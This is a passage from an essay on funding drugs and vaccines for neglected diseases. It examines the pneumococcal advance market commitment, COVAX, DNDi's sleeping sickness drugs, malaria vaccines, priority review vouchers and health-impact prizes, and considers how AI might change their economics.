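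Rapid progress in AI could also shorten the delay. In the model, the falling cost of machines drives both growth in rich countries and adoption in poor ones. If costs fell twice as fast, the delay would shrink from ten years to five, and the eventual income ratio would fall from 5 to 2.2.

However, Comin and Mestieri found that once a technology had reached non-Western countries, people there used it on average only 47% as intensively as people in Western countries. That gap widened over two centuries even as technologies arrived sooner, and they think it explains most of the divergence in incomes. A country may have a few tractors within years of their invention but still do most of its farming by hand decades later.

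Latham-Proença allows for this by adding a few years to the delay. He acknowledges that a permanent shortfall would be different, because the country would never receive the full boost. If advanced economies gained 16 percentage points of annual growth and a poor country gained only eight, the income gap caused by AI would double about every nine years and would not level off. Ill-suited technology, weak institutions or a lack of electricity could all cause such a shortfall.

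South Korea and Taiwan quickly caught up with rich countries, but Mali's income per person went from about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 to about a twenty-fifth today. Ten years is therefore a reasonable guess for how long AI might take to reach the poorest countries, but assuming a fixed delay is probably too optimistic about how fully they would use it.

### What growth could and could not replace

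Growth could let poor countries pay for much of the existing health products that donors now fund. A government with several times its present income could buy its own HIV drugs and vaccines, as many middle-income countries already do. Richer families would also have better food, housing and sanitation, which prevent some infections without new medicine.

Growth would do less for people who stay poor in countries that become richer on average. Suppose 800,000 of the million people at risk of river fever escape it by moving into better housing. The other 200,000 still earn $2,000 a year, and together they could pay only $8 million for a cure, compared with $40 million for the original million. Far fewer people would suffer, but a profit-seeking firm would have even less reason to help those who did. Diseases such as sleeping sickness, which mainly affects remote rural areas, could follow this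 pattern.

Growth also cannot help people who die before it arrives. Vaccines and medicines can reach them sooner, and may speed up growth. Amodei expects that eradicating AIDS, malaria and parasitic worms would make workers in poor countries much more productive. If he is right, waiting for growth to pay for health programmes would delay that growth, although the evidence that health programmes lead to lasting growth is less certain than the evidence that they save lives.

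## How did the pneumococcal vaccine commitment work, and what did it achieve?

Until incomes grow, donors can try to create a market for products that poor people can't afford. In an advance market commitment, donors promise to help pay for a product before it exists, or before companies have built enough factories to supply it. The economist Michael Kremer proposed the idea in 2000 and developed it with fellow economist Rachel Glennerster in their 2004 book *Strong Medicine*. Its first large trial was a $1.5 billion programme for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis in young children.

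### Top-ups, price caps and hold-up

Kremer and Glennerster had in mind diseases such as malaria, which had no vaccine and few patients who could pay for one. In their proposal, donors promise to top up the price of each dose of a vaccine that meets an agreed standard. A company gets the top-ups only if it accepts a price cap close to marginal cost. The top-ups pay for the research, as high prices do under a patent, and the cap keeps the product affordable.

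Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, describe another reason companies hesitate to invest, which economists call hold-up. Suppose a company spends $300 million on a factory that will make 100 million doses, and each dose costs $2 in labour and materials. The company needs $5 a dose to break even. But once the factory is built, an agency that buys for dozens of countries can offer $2.50. The company accepts, because otherwise the factory would sit idle, and it loses $250 million. A company that foresees this will build a smaller factory, or none. The risk is greater for a vaccine that saves children's lives, because there is political pressure to keep its price low.

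A binding promise made before the company invests reduces this risk, but a simple top-up on each dose may not lead the company to build a large enough factory. A sole supplier would eventually collect the whole fund whatever its capacity. At $3.50 a dose, a $1.5 billion fund covers 429 million doses. A supplier that could make 200 million doses a year would collect all the money in just over two years, while one that could make only 55 million a year would take just under eight.

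Snyder, Begor and Berndt, in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*, estimated the effect of tying a company's share of the fund to the capacity it promised. In their model, a sole supplier facing a simple top-up chose to make 55 million doses a year. Under the capacity rule, it supplied the full 200 million, and the net benefit to society rose from $1.7 billion to $9.1 billion. The rule made no difference with three competing manufacturers, because each already had to supply more to get a larger share of the fund.

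Linking the money to capacity can also reduce supply. When Snyder and colleagues raised the fixed cost of capacity in their model from $4 to $10 a dose, the sole supplier rejected the linked offer and produced no doses. Under the simple top-up, it would still have produced 32 million doses a year.

### How the contracts worked

In 2007 Britain, Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia and the Gates Foundation pledged the $1.5 billion. Early planning had focused on malaria, but the planners switched to pneumococcus because it killed so many children and because they could expect results quickly. At the time of the pledge, the WHO estimated that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. The American company Wyeth, which Pfizer bought in 2009, had sold a vaccine since 2000, but it covered only seven strains and left out some that are important in Africa and Asia.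 Wyeth and GSK were already running late-stage trials of vaccines that covered more strains.

Gavi launched the programme in 2009 for 73 lower-income countries. Companies competed for ten-year contracts to sell the vaccine for no more than $3.50 a dose. Gavi expected the countries to need 200 million doses a year, and the share of that total a company agreed to supply determined its share of the fund.

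In March 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year. That was 15% of the annual target, so each could earn 15% of the fund, or $225 million. *The Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Dalberg, 2013), a Gavi-commissioned evaluation, puts the top-up at $3.50 a dose on the first 21% of doses in each contract. This is consistent with the $225 million, which pays for about 64 million top-ups, or about 21% of the 300 million doses in each contract.

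| One contract for 30 million doses a year | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total doses over ten years | 300 million |
| Share of the fund | $225 million |
| Doses with a top-up | 64 million |
| Company's income per dose with the top-up | $7.00 |
| Company's income per dose afterwards | $3.50 |
| Average income per dose over the contract | $4.25 |

Later contracts followed the same rule. By 2014 GSK and Pfizer had agreed to supply 1.46 billion doses and could earn $1.095 billion, according to Market Bookshelf's *Advanced Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines*. They had committed to supply 73% of the two billion doses Gavi wanted over ten years and could earn the same share of the fund.

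The $1.5 billion paid only for the top-ups. Gavi paid most of the basic price of up to $3.50, and the poorest countries contributed 20 cents a dose. Snyder and colleagues calculated that Gavi itself would pay $6.3 billion if countries used all 200 million doses a year for ten years. The commitment therefore cost much more than $1.5 billion, and companies had to trust that Gavi would keep raising money.

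The companies also had to trust that countries would order the vaccine. Each had to supply up to the amount it had promised, but Gavi did not have to buy it. UNICEF, which places Gavi's orders, guaranteed to buy 20% of a year's promised supply in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third. Dalberg estimates that these guarantees covered only 6% of the contracts' value.

In Snyder and colleagues' model, even such small guarantees were enough for a company to supply the full amount when demand was uncertain. But GSK and Pfizer told Dalberg that the guarantees were too small to affect their decisions. The companies may have had other reasons for confidence, such as the political support behind the programme, or they may have said this because they wanted larger guarantees next time.

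### Doses, prices and lives

The supply of pneumococcal vaccine to Gavi's countries rose from 3 million doses in 2010 to about 150 million in 2017. GSK and Pfizer together spent roughly $500 million on extra capacity, according to the final independent evaluation, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021). Gavi (2020) told its board that the vaccine reached its first Gavi country about a year after rich countries began using it, compared with a typical delay of ten years.

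Kremer and colleagues report that 60 of the 73 countries had the vaccine by 2016, but Gavi's final evaluation gives the same number for the end of 2020. By 2018, nearly half of the children in the 73 countries were getting all three doses, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Coverage of children was well below the share of countries with the vaccine, mainly because India, by far the largest of the 73, began only in 2017 and in just five states. India expanded it nationwide in 2021. The WHO and UNICEF estimate that about two-thirds of the world's infants received a full course in 2024.

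Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives, and Gavi's final evaluation puts the total at 752,000 by 2020. Researchers cannot count prevented deaths directly, so they multiply the number of vaccinated children by the estimated share who would otherwise have died. The original target was to prevent seven million deaths by 2030, but a 2015 evaluation lowered the forecast to just over three million because newer research suggested that the disease killed fewer children than the planners had thought.

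The vaccine was good value even so. Kremer and colleagues put its cost at $83 per DALY prevented at the programme's first prices. By their figures, a dose cost about $5.25 (the $3.50 price, an average top-up of 75 cents and $1 for delivery) and prevented about 0.063 DALYs.

Prices fell slowly at first. By 2020 GSK had cut its price from $3.50 to $3.05 a dose, and Pfizer had cut its price to $2.90. Then the Serum Institute of India, a large maker of low-cost vaccines, agreed to supply ten million doses a year for ten years at $2 each, according to Gavi's *Pneumonia vaccine price drops dramatically for lower-income countries* (2020). The institute earned 5% of the fund, or $75 million.

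The top-up rule gave companies little reason to compete on price. Donors raised a company's income to $7 a dose whatever it charged, so the Serum Institute would get a $5 top-up on each dose until its $75 million share of the fund ran out. A company that lowered its price would collect its share sooner, but the share wouldn't grow. The final evaluators thought this rule and the Serum Institute's late arrival probably explained the weak competition.

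Even $3.50 was far below what other buyers paid. In 2019 lower-income countries in the Americas paid at least $12 a dose, and the US government paid $137. Indonesia, buying on its own, paid almost $20 and had postponed its national programme. As the commitment neared its end, the Indonesian government changed its rules so that it could buy through UNICEF at Pfizer's price of $2.90. It then went ahead with a nationwide rollout.

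### Early shortages

Supply did not keep up with demand in the first few years. Between 2012 and 2014 the shortage reached 29 million doses and delayed the vaccine's introduction in 23 countries, according to MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020). As a result, an estimated 26 million children were born without access to the vaccine.

MSF blames forecasts that were too low. Boston Consulting Group's *The Advance Market Commitment Pilot for Pneumococcal Vaccines* (2015), the evaluation that lowered the forecast of deaths prevented, instead points to UNICEF's decision to order less than it expected countries to need in the first three rounds of contracts. UNICEF wanted to keep part of the fund for a third manufacturer, which might bring prices down. GSK and Pfizer therefore expanded less than they otherwise might have.

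The final evaluation also contradicts MSF about the forecasts. Both companies complained that Gavi and UNICEF regularly overestimated how much vaccine countries would take and how soon, and that more doses were almost always reserved than shipped. The companies paid to store the surplus and began to rely on their own forecasts. This is a serious weakness in a programme that depends on manufacturers' confidence in future orders.

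The third manufacturer, the Serum Institute, was also late. Gavi had expected its vaccine around 2015, but it was not ready until 2020. For about a decade, donors held back money that could have paid for more supply, hoping for competition that came only as the programme closed.

### What would have happened anyway?

Some of the lives saved by the vaccine might have been saved without the commitment. Gavi decided to offer a pneumococcal vaccine in 2006, before donors had made their pledges. GSK seems to have begun planning a large factory in Singapore for low-income markets before discussions about the commitment started. Boston Consulting Group concluded that both companies expanded further because of the commitment, but could not separate its effect from those of Gavi's other spending, disease-awareness campaigns and a strong WHO recommendation.

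Kremer and colleagues accept that "we lack a valid counterfactual". For a rough comparison, they use the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi paid for over a similar period but without an advance market commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with worldwide coverage almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine.

They then estimated how many children would have missed the pneumococcal vaccine if it had followed the slower path. For each year, they multiplied the gap between the two ratios by the vaccine's worldwide coverage and by the number of infants in Gavi's countries. For example, if the gap in one year was 0.5, worldwide coverage was 40% and there were 80 million infants, the slower path would have left 16 million more children unvaccinated that year. Using the real figures for all years, they found that 67 million more children would have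 gone unvaccinated, with a loss of more than 12 million DALYs.

The final evaluators estimated that the pneumococcal vaccine would have saved 288,000 lives by 2020, instead of the 752,000 it did save, if its coverage had grown as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine's. If its coverage had followed the Hib vaccine's path, it would have saved 346,000. The evaluators call this method very imperfect.

Rotavirus vaccine spread slowly for several reasons unrelated to how donors paid for it. Snyder and colleagues mention early worries about its safety in developing countries and a shift in funding priorities. They think a lack of early funding may have slowed the Hib vaccine too. The comparisons are also not fully independent. Some countries chose to introduce the pneumococcal vaccine next partly because rotavirus vaccine was in short supply, so the shortage may have helped the pneumococcal vaccine spread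 faster.

The pneumococcal vaccine also had an extra $1.5 billion behind it, so its faster spread might reflect the amount of money rather than how donors provided it. Nobody knows what Gavi could have achieved by spending the same sum on ordinary purchases. Kremer, Levin and Snyder state the limits of their comparison openly, but they helped to design the programme, which is another reason to treat the comparison with some caution.

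Most national officials interviewed in seven of the countries had never heard of the commitment. They chose the vaccine because pneumococcal disease killed many children, Gavi encouraged them to adopt it, and doses were available. If the commitment sped up adoption, it probably did so mainly by affecting the vaccine's supply and price.

Kremer and colleagues argue that the vaccine was such good value that the commitment was worthwhile even if it had only a small chance of speeding up adoption. By a rough calculation, the cost was about $175 per DALY averted if the commitment caused all of the 67 million extra immunisations. Those immunisations required about 200 million doses, which cost roughly $900 million at $3.50 each plus $1 each for delivery, and donors had also paid $1.31 billion in top-ups by 2020.

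If the commitment caused only a tenth of the extra immunisations, the cost rises to about $1,100 per DALY averted. That is still highly cost-effective by a WHO benchmark, under which averting a DALY should cost less than a country's yearly output per person, which averaged $1,638 across Gavi's countries in 2009. But donors could have achieved much more by spending the same money elsewhere. The calculation probably overstates the cost, since companies might have demanded a higher basic price without the top-ups.

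### Did donors pay too much?

MSF argues that donors chose the wrong disease. A pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, and poor countries lacked it because of its price, not a lack of research. By MSF's count, Pfizer and GSK received $1.238 billion, or 82% of the fund, for products they had begun developing before the commitment existed. The Serum Institute's executive director had predicted that most of the money would go to large drug companies, "with maybe a few crumbs left for us". The programme did not require Pfizer and GSK to reveal their costs or share their technology with manufacturers in developing countries.

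Dalberg's estimates partly support the complaint. Dalberg judged that companies needed a yearly return of 10% to 20% to take part, and in most of its scenarios they earned at least that much. A company with low production costs could have earned enough at $3.50 a dose with no top-up if it sold 750 million doses. A company with high costs would have needed at least $4 a dose and a cheap factory. The top-ups may therefore have been needed only to attract a second manufacturer, which donors wanted so that a fault at one factory would not stop the supply.

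These estimates are uncertain because neither company disclosed its costs. In early talks the manufacturers proposed $10 to $20 a dose, which may have been a bargaining position. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less than $3.50, because both stayed in the programme as prices fell.

Kremer and colleagues reply that the programme's designers could not have known this in advance, and that offering too little was much riskier than offering too much. Donors who overpay lose some money that could have done good elsewhere, but if they underpay and companies refuse, children go without the vaccine. A company might refuse even a price above its production costs because it also has to pay for a factory, or because it fears that richer countries will demand the same discount.

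They test this argument by comparing the $3.50 price with a price of $2. Suppose donors' best alternative is a health programme that costs $150 per DALY prevented. The $1.50 saved on each dose would then prevent another 0.01 DALYs. If the companies refuse, donors lose the 0.063 DALYs that a dose prevents, but they can put its $3.55 cost towards the alternative and prevent 0.024, so the net loss is 0.039. Donors should therefore offer $2 unless the risk of refusal is above about 25% (0.01 divided by 0.039). The first three rows of the table are from Kremer and colleagues, and the last applies their formula to a cheaper alternative.

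| Cost per DALY of the best alternative | Risk of refusal above which $3.50 is the better offer |
|---|---|
| $1,638 | 1.5% |
| $500 | 5.4% |
| $150 | 25% |
| $100 | 55% |

The argument for a generous price is very strong if donors have few good alternatives, but weak if they can avert DALYs for $100 each elsewhere. The calculation also assumes that a refusal by companies would be final, but donors could make a better offer later. However, companies that expected a second offer would have a reason to reject the first.

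Snyder and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which donors knew only that a dose cost between $3 and $4 to make. Raising the price cap from $3.50 to $3.75 increased the programme's net benefit from $7.5 billion to $8.7 billion, because a high-cost company would no longer refuse to take part.

Kremer and colleagues think donors may have been too strict in requiring countries to contribute 20 cents a dose. They calculate that dropping the contribution would have been worthwhile if it raised the number of vaccinated children by about 5%, even if the money could have averted a DALY elsewhere for $150. Early adoption throughout India could have raised the number by 53%. It is far from certain that the contribution was what held India back, but a 9% chance that it was would have been enough to justify dropping it.

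This reply does not answer all of MSF's objections. A generous price does not explain why donors failed to insist on seeing companies' costs, or why countries too rich for Gavi's help still pay several times as much. Donors could have asked for more information and wider access while offering the same amount of money, though companies might then have wanted more in return.

### From nearly finished products to distant ones

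The pneumococcal programme mostly tested whether a commitment can persuade companies to make more of a vaccine they have nearly finished developing. It was not a good test of the original aim, to get companies to invent vaccines for neglected diseases. The final evaluators found no evidence that the commitment sped up research on new pneumococcal vaccines. It did encourage GSK and Pfizer to develop four-dose vials, which made the vaccine cheaper to supply.

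The Serum Institute's vaccine came closest to testing whether the commitment could encourage earlier-stage research, and it arrived five years late even though the Gates Foundation had also helped fund its development upfront. Scientific problems, slow trials and patent disputes delayed several manufacturers. Similarly, Finkelstein's study of American vaccine policies found that higher rewards led companies to start more human trials but produced no clear increase in earlier research.

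A product that is far from market needs a much larger reward because the company takes more risk and waits longer for its money. A company that spends $100 million on a project with a one in ten chance of success needs a reward of $1 billion to break even. If the reward comes twelve years later and investors want 10% a year, it needs about $3.1 billion. In 2005 a working group at the Center for Global Development, an American research institute, suggested about $3 billion for each disease. The group thought a successful commitment might cost less than $15 per DALY, far less than the pneumococcal vaccine, but nobody has tested that estimate.

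Donors also find it harder to describe a distant product in advance. Published trials showed how well the pneumococcal vaccines worked, and the main uncertainty was what they cost to make. For a malaria vaccine in early development, even scientists may not know what is possible. The need may also change. Kremer and colleagues point out that even an excellent malaria vaccine would be useless if genetic modification had wiped out the mosquitoes that carry the disease. Asking countries to pay part of the price helps donors avoid paying for a product that countries no longer want.

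Donors reserved money for a third pneumococcal manufacturer to encourage competition and lower prices. But the first company to invent a vaccine has less reason to take the risk if it expects to share the reward with later ones. Kremer and Glennerster would have concentrated the reward on a single supplier and relied on the price cap to protect buyers. That requires a contract strict enough to keep prices low and supplies steady for many years, which may be hard to enforce.

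Politics favours nearly finished products, because companies that have one can lobby for a commitment that suits it and politicians prefer results while they are still in office. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several commitments together, so that quick successes help maintain support for the commitments that take longer.

Many products for neglected diseases fall between these cases. They look promising but still need expensive trials, as the tuberculosis vaccine M72/AS01E did. The pneumococcal programme provides little evidence about such products either, because GSK and Pfizer could expect sales in rich countries to cover the cost of their trials. Gavi's 73 countries made up only about 10% of the world market by value. A vaccine without rich customers would need a commitment large enough to pay for its trials as well as its factories.

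### Ebola, COVID-19 and African manufacturing

Gavi has since used similar promises for other vaccines. In 2016 it paid Merck $5 million towards future purchases of an Ebola vaccine. In return, Merck agreed to apply for a licence and to keep 300,000 doses ready for emergencies. Health workers used the vaccine in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from 2018, before regulators approved it. This vaccine was also close to completion when Gavi made the deal, since a trial in Guinea had already given very promising results.

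The COVID-19 commitment was much larger. Gavi launched it in June 2020, aiming to raise $2 billion to secure vaccines for developing countries, according to Gavi's *World leaders make historic commitments to provide equal access to vaccines* (2020). Health Policy Watch's *US$ 8.8 Billion Pledged for Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance* reported that about $177.5 million came from the pneumococcal fund. The commitment was part of COVAX, an international programme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, and covered 92 lower-income economies. It aimed to give them vaccines at the same time as richer ones, according to 3ie's *Study of the COVAX Facility and Advance Market Commitment*.

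Despite its name, it worked quite differently from the pneumococcal programme. Gavi negotiated separate deals with individual manufacturers instead of offering them all the same terms. The WHO's rules determined how many doses each country received, so companies did not have to guess which vaccine countries would choose. Every country wanted vaccines and there were too few for all of them, so demand was not the problem.

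Much of the money came after rich countries had already reserved large amounts of vaccine. In February 2021, when vaccination was well under way in Europe and the United States, Germany pledged €980 million, the European Union pledged €500 million, and the United States allocated $2 billion for that year (Gavi, 2021). India then restricted exports from the Serum Institute, one of COVAX's main suppliers, during a severe outbreak at home. In June, Gavi approved $775 million to help lower-income economies deliver the vaccines, and its chair said Africa had the lowest coverage in the world (Gavi, 2021).

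COVAX had hoped to supply two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered its billionth only in January 2022. By the time it closed at the end of 2023, it had supplied nearly two billion. Gavi credits it with preventing an estimated 2.7 million deaths in lower-income economies. COVAX brought vaccines to many people who might not otherwise have received them, but later than people in rich countries got theirs. A commitment to buy could not secure early doses when richer buyers had signed contracts first and governments could stop exports.

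Partly in response, Gavi launched the African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator in 2024, which offers up to $1.2 billion over ten years to companies that make vaccines in Africa. It pays them when a vaccine meets the WHO's standards and again when they win orders to supply it. This addresses MSF's complaint that the pneumococcal programme did little for manufacturers in developing countries. But the payments reward companies mainly for where they make vaccines, so the programme does not test whether a promise of future sales can lead companies to develop a vaccine that does not yet exist.

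## What else can steer research toward neglected diseases?

Under an advance market commitment, companies choose the projects and bear the risk of failure. Donors can instead choose a project themselves and pay for the research, as they have usually had to do for diseases with almost no paying patients.

### Nonprofit drug developers

A product development partnership is a nonprofit that manages the development of a drug or vaccine, usually without laboratories or factories of its own. It decides what patients need, pays universities and contractors for research, and finds a company to make the product. Its donors provide push funding.

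DNDi, the nonprofit behind the recent sleeping sickness drugs, works this way. By 2009 its combination of eflornithine and nifurtimox had made treatment much safer, but patients still needed infusions in a hospital and a lumbar puncture to show whether the parasite had reached the brain. DNDi wanted pills that would cure both stages of the disease. It and its partners screened more than 700 compounds from 15 sources, according to DNDi's *15 Years of Needs-Driven Innovation for Access* (2019). They found fexinidazole, which the German company Hoechst had begun studying in the 1970s and was no longer under patent.

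In the main trial, fexinidazole worked in 91% of late-stage patients, compared with 98% for the older combination, but patients could take fexinidazole as tablets for ten days. The European Medicines Agency, which also reviews some medicines for use outside Europe, gave it a positive opinion in November 2018. The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) approved it a month later.

Acoziborole, the single-dose drug that followed, cures up to 96% of patients. The European agency backed it in February 2026, and the DRC approved it on 12 June for patients aged 12 and over who weigh at least 40 kilograms. DNDi reports that Sanofi will donate the drug through the WHO, so patients will pay nothing. In November, health officials trained 150 doctors, nurses and laboratory technicians from 50 facilities in two Congolese provinces to use it, according to allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026). The approval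 covers only the West and Central African form of the disease. In *Winning the endgame against sleeping sickness*, Kaiser (2026) found that acoziborole also kills the rarer East African parasite in the laboratory and expects it to work in patients with that form.

DNDi publishes what it spends, which few drug companies do. The figures below are in millions of euros, and the later-stage costs for acoziborole are a 2019 projection.

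| Stage | Fexinidazole | Acoziborole |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and laboratory tests | 7.2 | 22.6 |
| First human trials | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Later trials and registration | 43.8 | 30.0 |
| Total | 55.4 | 57.8 |

Both projects were lucky, since most candidates fail. Allowing for an average failure rate, DNDi estimates that a new drug costs it €60 million to €190 million. Sertkaya and colleagues estimated $379 million for a drug against infection, but that includes the return investors expect, which a grant-funded nonprofit doesn't have to pay. DNDi also runs smaller trials in cheaper places and pays its staff no more than half of what the industry does. Its estimate leaves out studies after registration and in-kind help from companies, which is worth about an eighth of DNDi's spending.

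A cruder check gives a similar result. By 2019 DNDi had raised more than €550 million and delivered eight treatments, or about €69 million each. Most of the eight were new combinations or formulations of old drugs, which are much cheaper to develop, but much of the money went to projects still under way.

Reported cases of sleeping sickness have fallen by 98% since 1999, according to allAfrica (2026). Screening campaigns, tsetse fly control and donated older drugs caused most of the fall before fexinidazole was available, so the new pills deserve little of the credit. In 2024 the DRC reported 330 cases, more than half of the African total. If Africa has 660 cases a year, acoziborole's development will have cost almost €9,000 for each patient over ten years. No company could recover that from villagers in the Congo. The investment makes sense mainly as a way to eliminate the disease, because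 a health worker can give the single dose where there is no hospital.

If AI had cut discovery costs by 90%, it would have saved about €20 million on acoziborole but only €6.5 million on fexinidazole, which had already been discovered. The cut would not have shortened the trials. Acoziborole entered human testing in 2012 and was approved 14 years later.

### Two malaria vaccines

In 1987, scientists at the company that became GSK created RTS,S, which later became the first malaria vaccine to win a WHO recommendation. They worked with the US Army, which wanted to protect soldiers. The vaccine had poor commercial prospects because the people who needed it most were young children in Africa, and in 2001 GSK partnered with the nonprofit PATH. By 2015, GSK had spent more than $365 million and expected to spend at least $200 million more. The Gates Foundation had contributed over $200 million through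 PATH.

The final trial enrolled about 15,500 infants and young children in seven African countries. Among those who were at least five months old at the start, four doses reduced malaria cases by 36% over four years. The reduction was roughly half in the first year, but protection then faded.

European regulators gave RTS,S a positive opinion in 2015, but the WHO wanted to know whether ordinary clinics could deliver four doses. Ghana, Kenya and Malawi began a pilot programme in 2019, and the WHO recommended the vaccine in 2021, 34 years after its invention. In the pilot areas, deaths from all causes except injury fell by 13% among children old enough to receive it.

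The second vaccine, R21, took much less time. Researchers at the University of Oxford designed it to carry a higher proportion of the same malaria protein. They began human trials in 2015, and the WHO recommended it in October 2023. In a trial of 4,800 children, R21 reduced cases over the first year by 75% where malaria is seasonal and by 68% where it occurs all year. These results are hard to compare with the first vaccine's 36%, because they cover one year instead of four and because children at the seasonal sites received R21 just before the malaria season. Nobody has compared the two vaccines directly, and the WHO says it has no evidence that either works better.

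R21 is clearly cheaper than RTS,S. The Serum Institute of India, which makes R21, first charged just under $4 a dose, and a deal with Gavi and UNICEF in November 2025 should bring that down to $2.99. RTS,S has cost about $10 a dose, and GSK and the Indian company Bharat Biotech have promised to get it below $5 by 2028.

Push funding took RTS,S, the first malaria vaccine, through its trials. That long and expensive work helped R21, the second, by showing that the protein was a good target and giving African research centres experience with large malaria trials. Gavi's 2021 decision to pay for malaria vaccines then attracted private money to R21, because the Serum Institute could expect a buyer. The company helped fund the main trial and built the capacity to make 100 million doses a year.

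AI may lead to better malaria vaccines. Oxford scientists have used AlphaFold, along with laboratory methods, to work out the shape of a protein that the parasite needs to infect mosquitoes, which could help them design a vaccine that stops transmission. But the malaria vaccine RTS,S took 34 years, and faster design would not have shortened the last 12, which came after its final trial began.

### Priority review vouchers

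The US government has tried to attract companies to neglected diseases without spending public money on rewards. It gives a priority review voucher to a company that wins approval for a qualifying drug or vaccine. The voucher entitles its holder to a review of another drug in about six months instead of ten. The company can use the voucher itself or sell it to another company that expects large sales from a drug and wants them to start sooner.

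David Ridley and two colleagues at Duke University proposed the vouchers in 2006, and Congress adopted the idea the next year. Ridley and Chenxi Xu estimate that a faster review is worth about $500 million per drug on average (*In Drug Development, Speed Matters*, Duke Today, 2026). Vouchers recently sold for about $200 million. So on average the buyers, mostly large drug companies, get more of the value than the companies that developed the neglected-disease drugs.

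GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, found that vouchers sold for anywhere from about $67 million to $350 million up to 2019. Ridley reports that investors told him they had no interest in tropical diseases when they expected a voucher to sell for $100 million, but were interested at close to $200 million. Several tropical disease vouchers sold for only about $100 million between 2019 and 2024.

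By November 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration had awarded 14 tropical disease vouchers, according to FDA Law Blog's *Can the Tropical PRV Have Its Moment (Again?)* (2025). They went to products for diseases including malaria, tuberculosis, river blindness and sleeping sickness. But doctors outside the United States had already used at least five of the products for about a decade or more, and one product was a cholera vaccine for travellers.

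The best-known case is miltefosine, a drug for leishmaniasis that India approved in 2002 and US regulators approved in March 2014. The Canadian company Knight Therapeutics obtained the resulting voucher. Knight put it up for auction that August, as RAPS's *Gilead makes record setting purchase* describes, and Gilead bought it for $125 million and used it to speed up the review of an HIV drug. The rules required only that the active ingredient be new to the United States, so the voucher rewarded US approval of an existing drug far more than it rewarded research.

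Congress tightened the voucher rules in 2017. A company's application must now include at least one new clinical study that the company ran or sponsored and that was essential to the approval, according to FDA's *Tropical Disease Priority Review Voucher Program*. The company must also declare that it had not used the study to seek approval in India, Brazil, Thailand or various other countries before late September 2007. Miltefosine would probably not have qualified under these rules. An old drug can still earn a voucher if a company does new research on it, as Bayer did when it tested nifurtimox in children with Chagas disease.

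Moxidectin, a treatment for river blindness, is the best example of a voucher working as intended. Its development had stalled at a manufacturer, and bringing it to US approval may have cost more than $50 million. Mark Sullivan, who runs the nonprofit that developed it, told Duke University that the voucher's value attracted the money for the final stages. Investors still hesitated until two other vouchers had sold. They also expected a return, which left less of the proceeds for getting the drug to patients.

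The evidence that the voucher has a wider effect on research is weak. GAO found only a few studies, which reported little or no effect on drug development. Kerr, Henry and Miller (2018), in *Is the priority review voucher program stimulating new drug development*, found that many more drugs were in development for malaria and tuberculosis, but not for other eligible diseases. Donors also gave much of their money to malaria and tuberculosis during those years, so the voucher may not have caused the increase. The voucher is worth the same whichever disease a company chooses, so if it had been a strong incentive by itself, it should have worked for the other diseases too.

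The voucher does so little for early research partly because most early drugs fail and the rest take years to reach approval. By the average success rates that DNDi uses, a drug for an infection that is about to enter human trials has a 22% chance of approval, so a $200 million voucher is worth an average of $43 million to the drug's developer. If approval is seven years away and investors want a 10% annual return, that falls to $22 million today. For a drug that already works and needs only registration, the voucher is worth nearly its full price.

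Winning a voucher doesn't oblige a company to supply the drug to poor countries or make it affordable there. Rethink Priorities' *Priority review vouchers for tropical diseases* (2023) could judge how widely patients used seven of the rewarded products. Use was high for three, medium for two and low for two.

The tropical disease programme has no expiry date. The value of its vouchers also depends on a separate programme for rare childhood diseases, which has issued about 70% of all vouchers. When that programme lapsed in December 2024, FDA Law Blog suggested that scarcity might push prices back above $300 million. Congress has since extended it to September 2029, according to Akin Gump's *Congress Rallies to Extend Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program*. Childhood disease vouchers have recently sold for $190 million, according to Egetis Therapeutics, and $195 million, according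 to RTTNews' *Denali Monetizes FDA Voucher For $195M*. A third programme, which the head of the Food and Drug Administration created for other national priorities, is on hold, according to Barrie's *FDA puts commissioner’s priority voucher framework on ice* (2026).

AI could make a voucher of this size much more effective. In the earlier example of an unprofitable drug, $200 million would cover less than a quarter of the original $850 million gap, but all of the $190 million gap that remained after AI made both discovery and trials cheaper.

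But AI could also reduce the price of vouchers. If it led to many more drugs for rare and tropical diseases, companies would have more vouchers to sell, although there might also be more best-selling drugs to use them on. AI may also help regulators review drugs faster. The Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an AI assistant in 2025, and if AI cut the standard review from ten months to eight, a voucher would save two months instead of four and lose about half its value.

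### Prizes and the Health Impact Fund

A prize is the simplest form of pull funding. In 2014 a British foundation offered £8 million for a quick test that would help doctors avoid prescribing unnecessary antibiotics. Ten years later, the prize went to a Swedish-made device that takes 45 minutes to detect bacteria in urine and identify an antibiotic that will kill them. A prize works best when the sponsor can describe the product in advance. It leaves the winner free to sell to whoever pays most.

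The Health Impact Fund, which the philosopher Thomas Pogge and the economist Aidan Hollis proposed in 2008, would pay for better health instead of a specified product. A company could register any new medicine but would have to sell it everywhere at about the cost of making it. In return, the fund would pay the company every year for ten years. After that, generic manufacturers could copy the medicine freely. Companies that preferred to charge high prices under a patent could stay out.

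Each year the fund would divide a fixed pool of money among the registered medicines according to how much health each had produced:

payment = pool × (health gain from this medicine ÷ health gain from all registered medicines)

Pogge and Hollis measure health gains in quality-adjusted life years, which are similar to DALYs. If the fund has $600 million to distribute for a year in which three medicines together prevent six million DALYs, it pays $100 per DALY prevented. If a malaria drug that prevents another four million then joins, the rate falls to $60.

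| Medicine | DALYs prevented | Payment with three medicines | Payment with four |
|---|---|---|---|
| River fever cure | 2 million | $200 million | $120 million |
| Asthma inhaler | 3 million | $300 million | $180 million |
| Blood pressure pill | 1 million | $100 million | $60 million |
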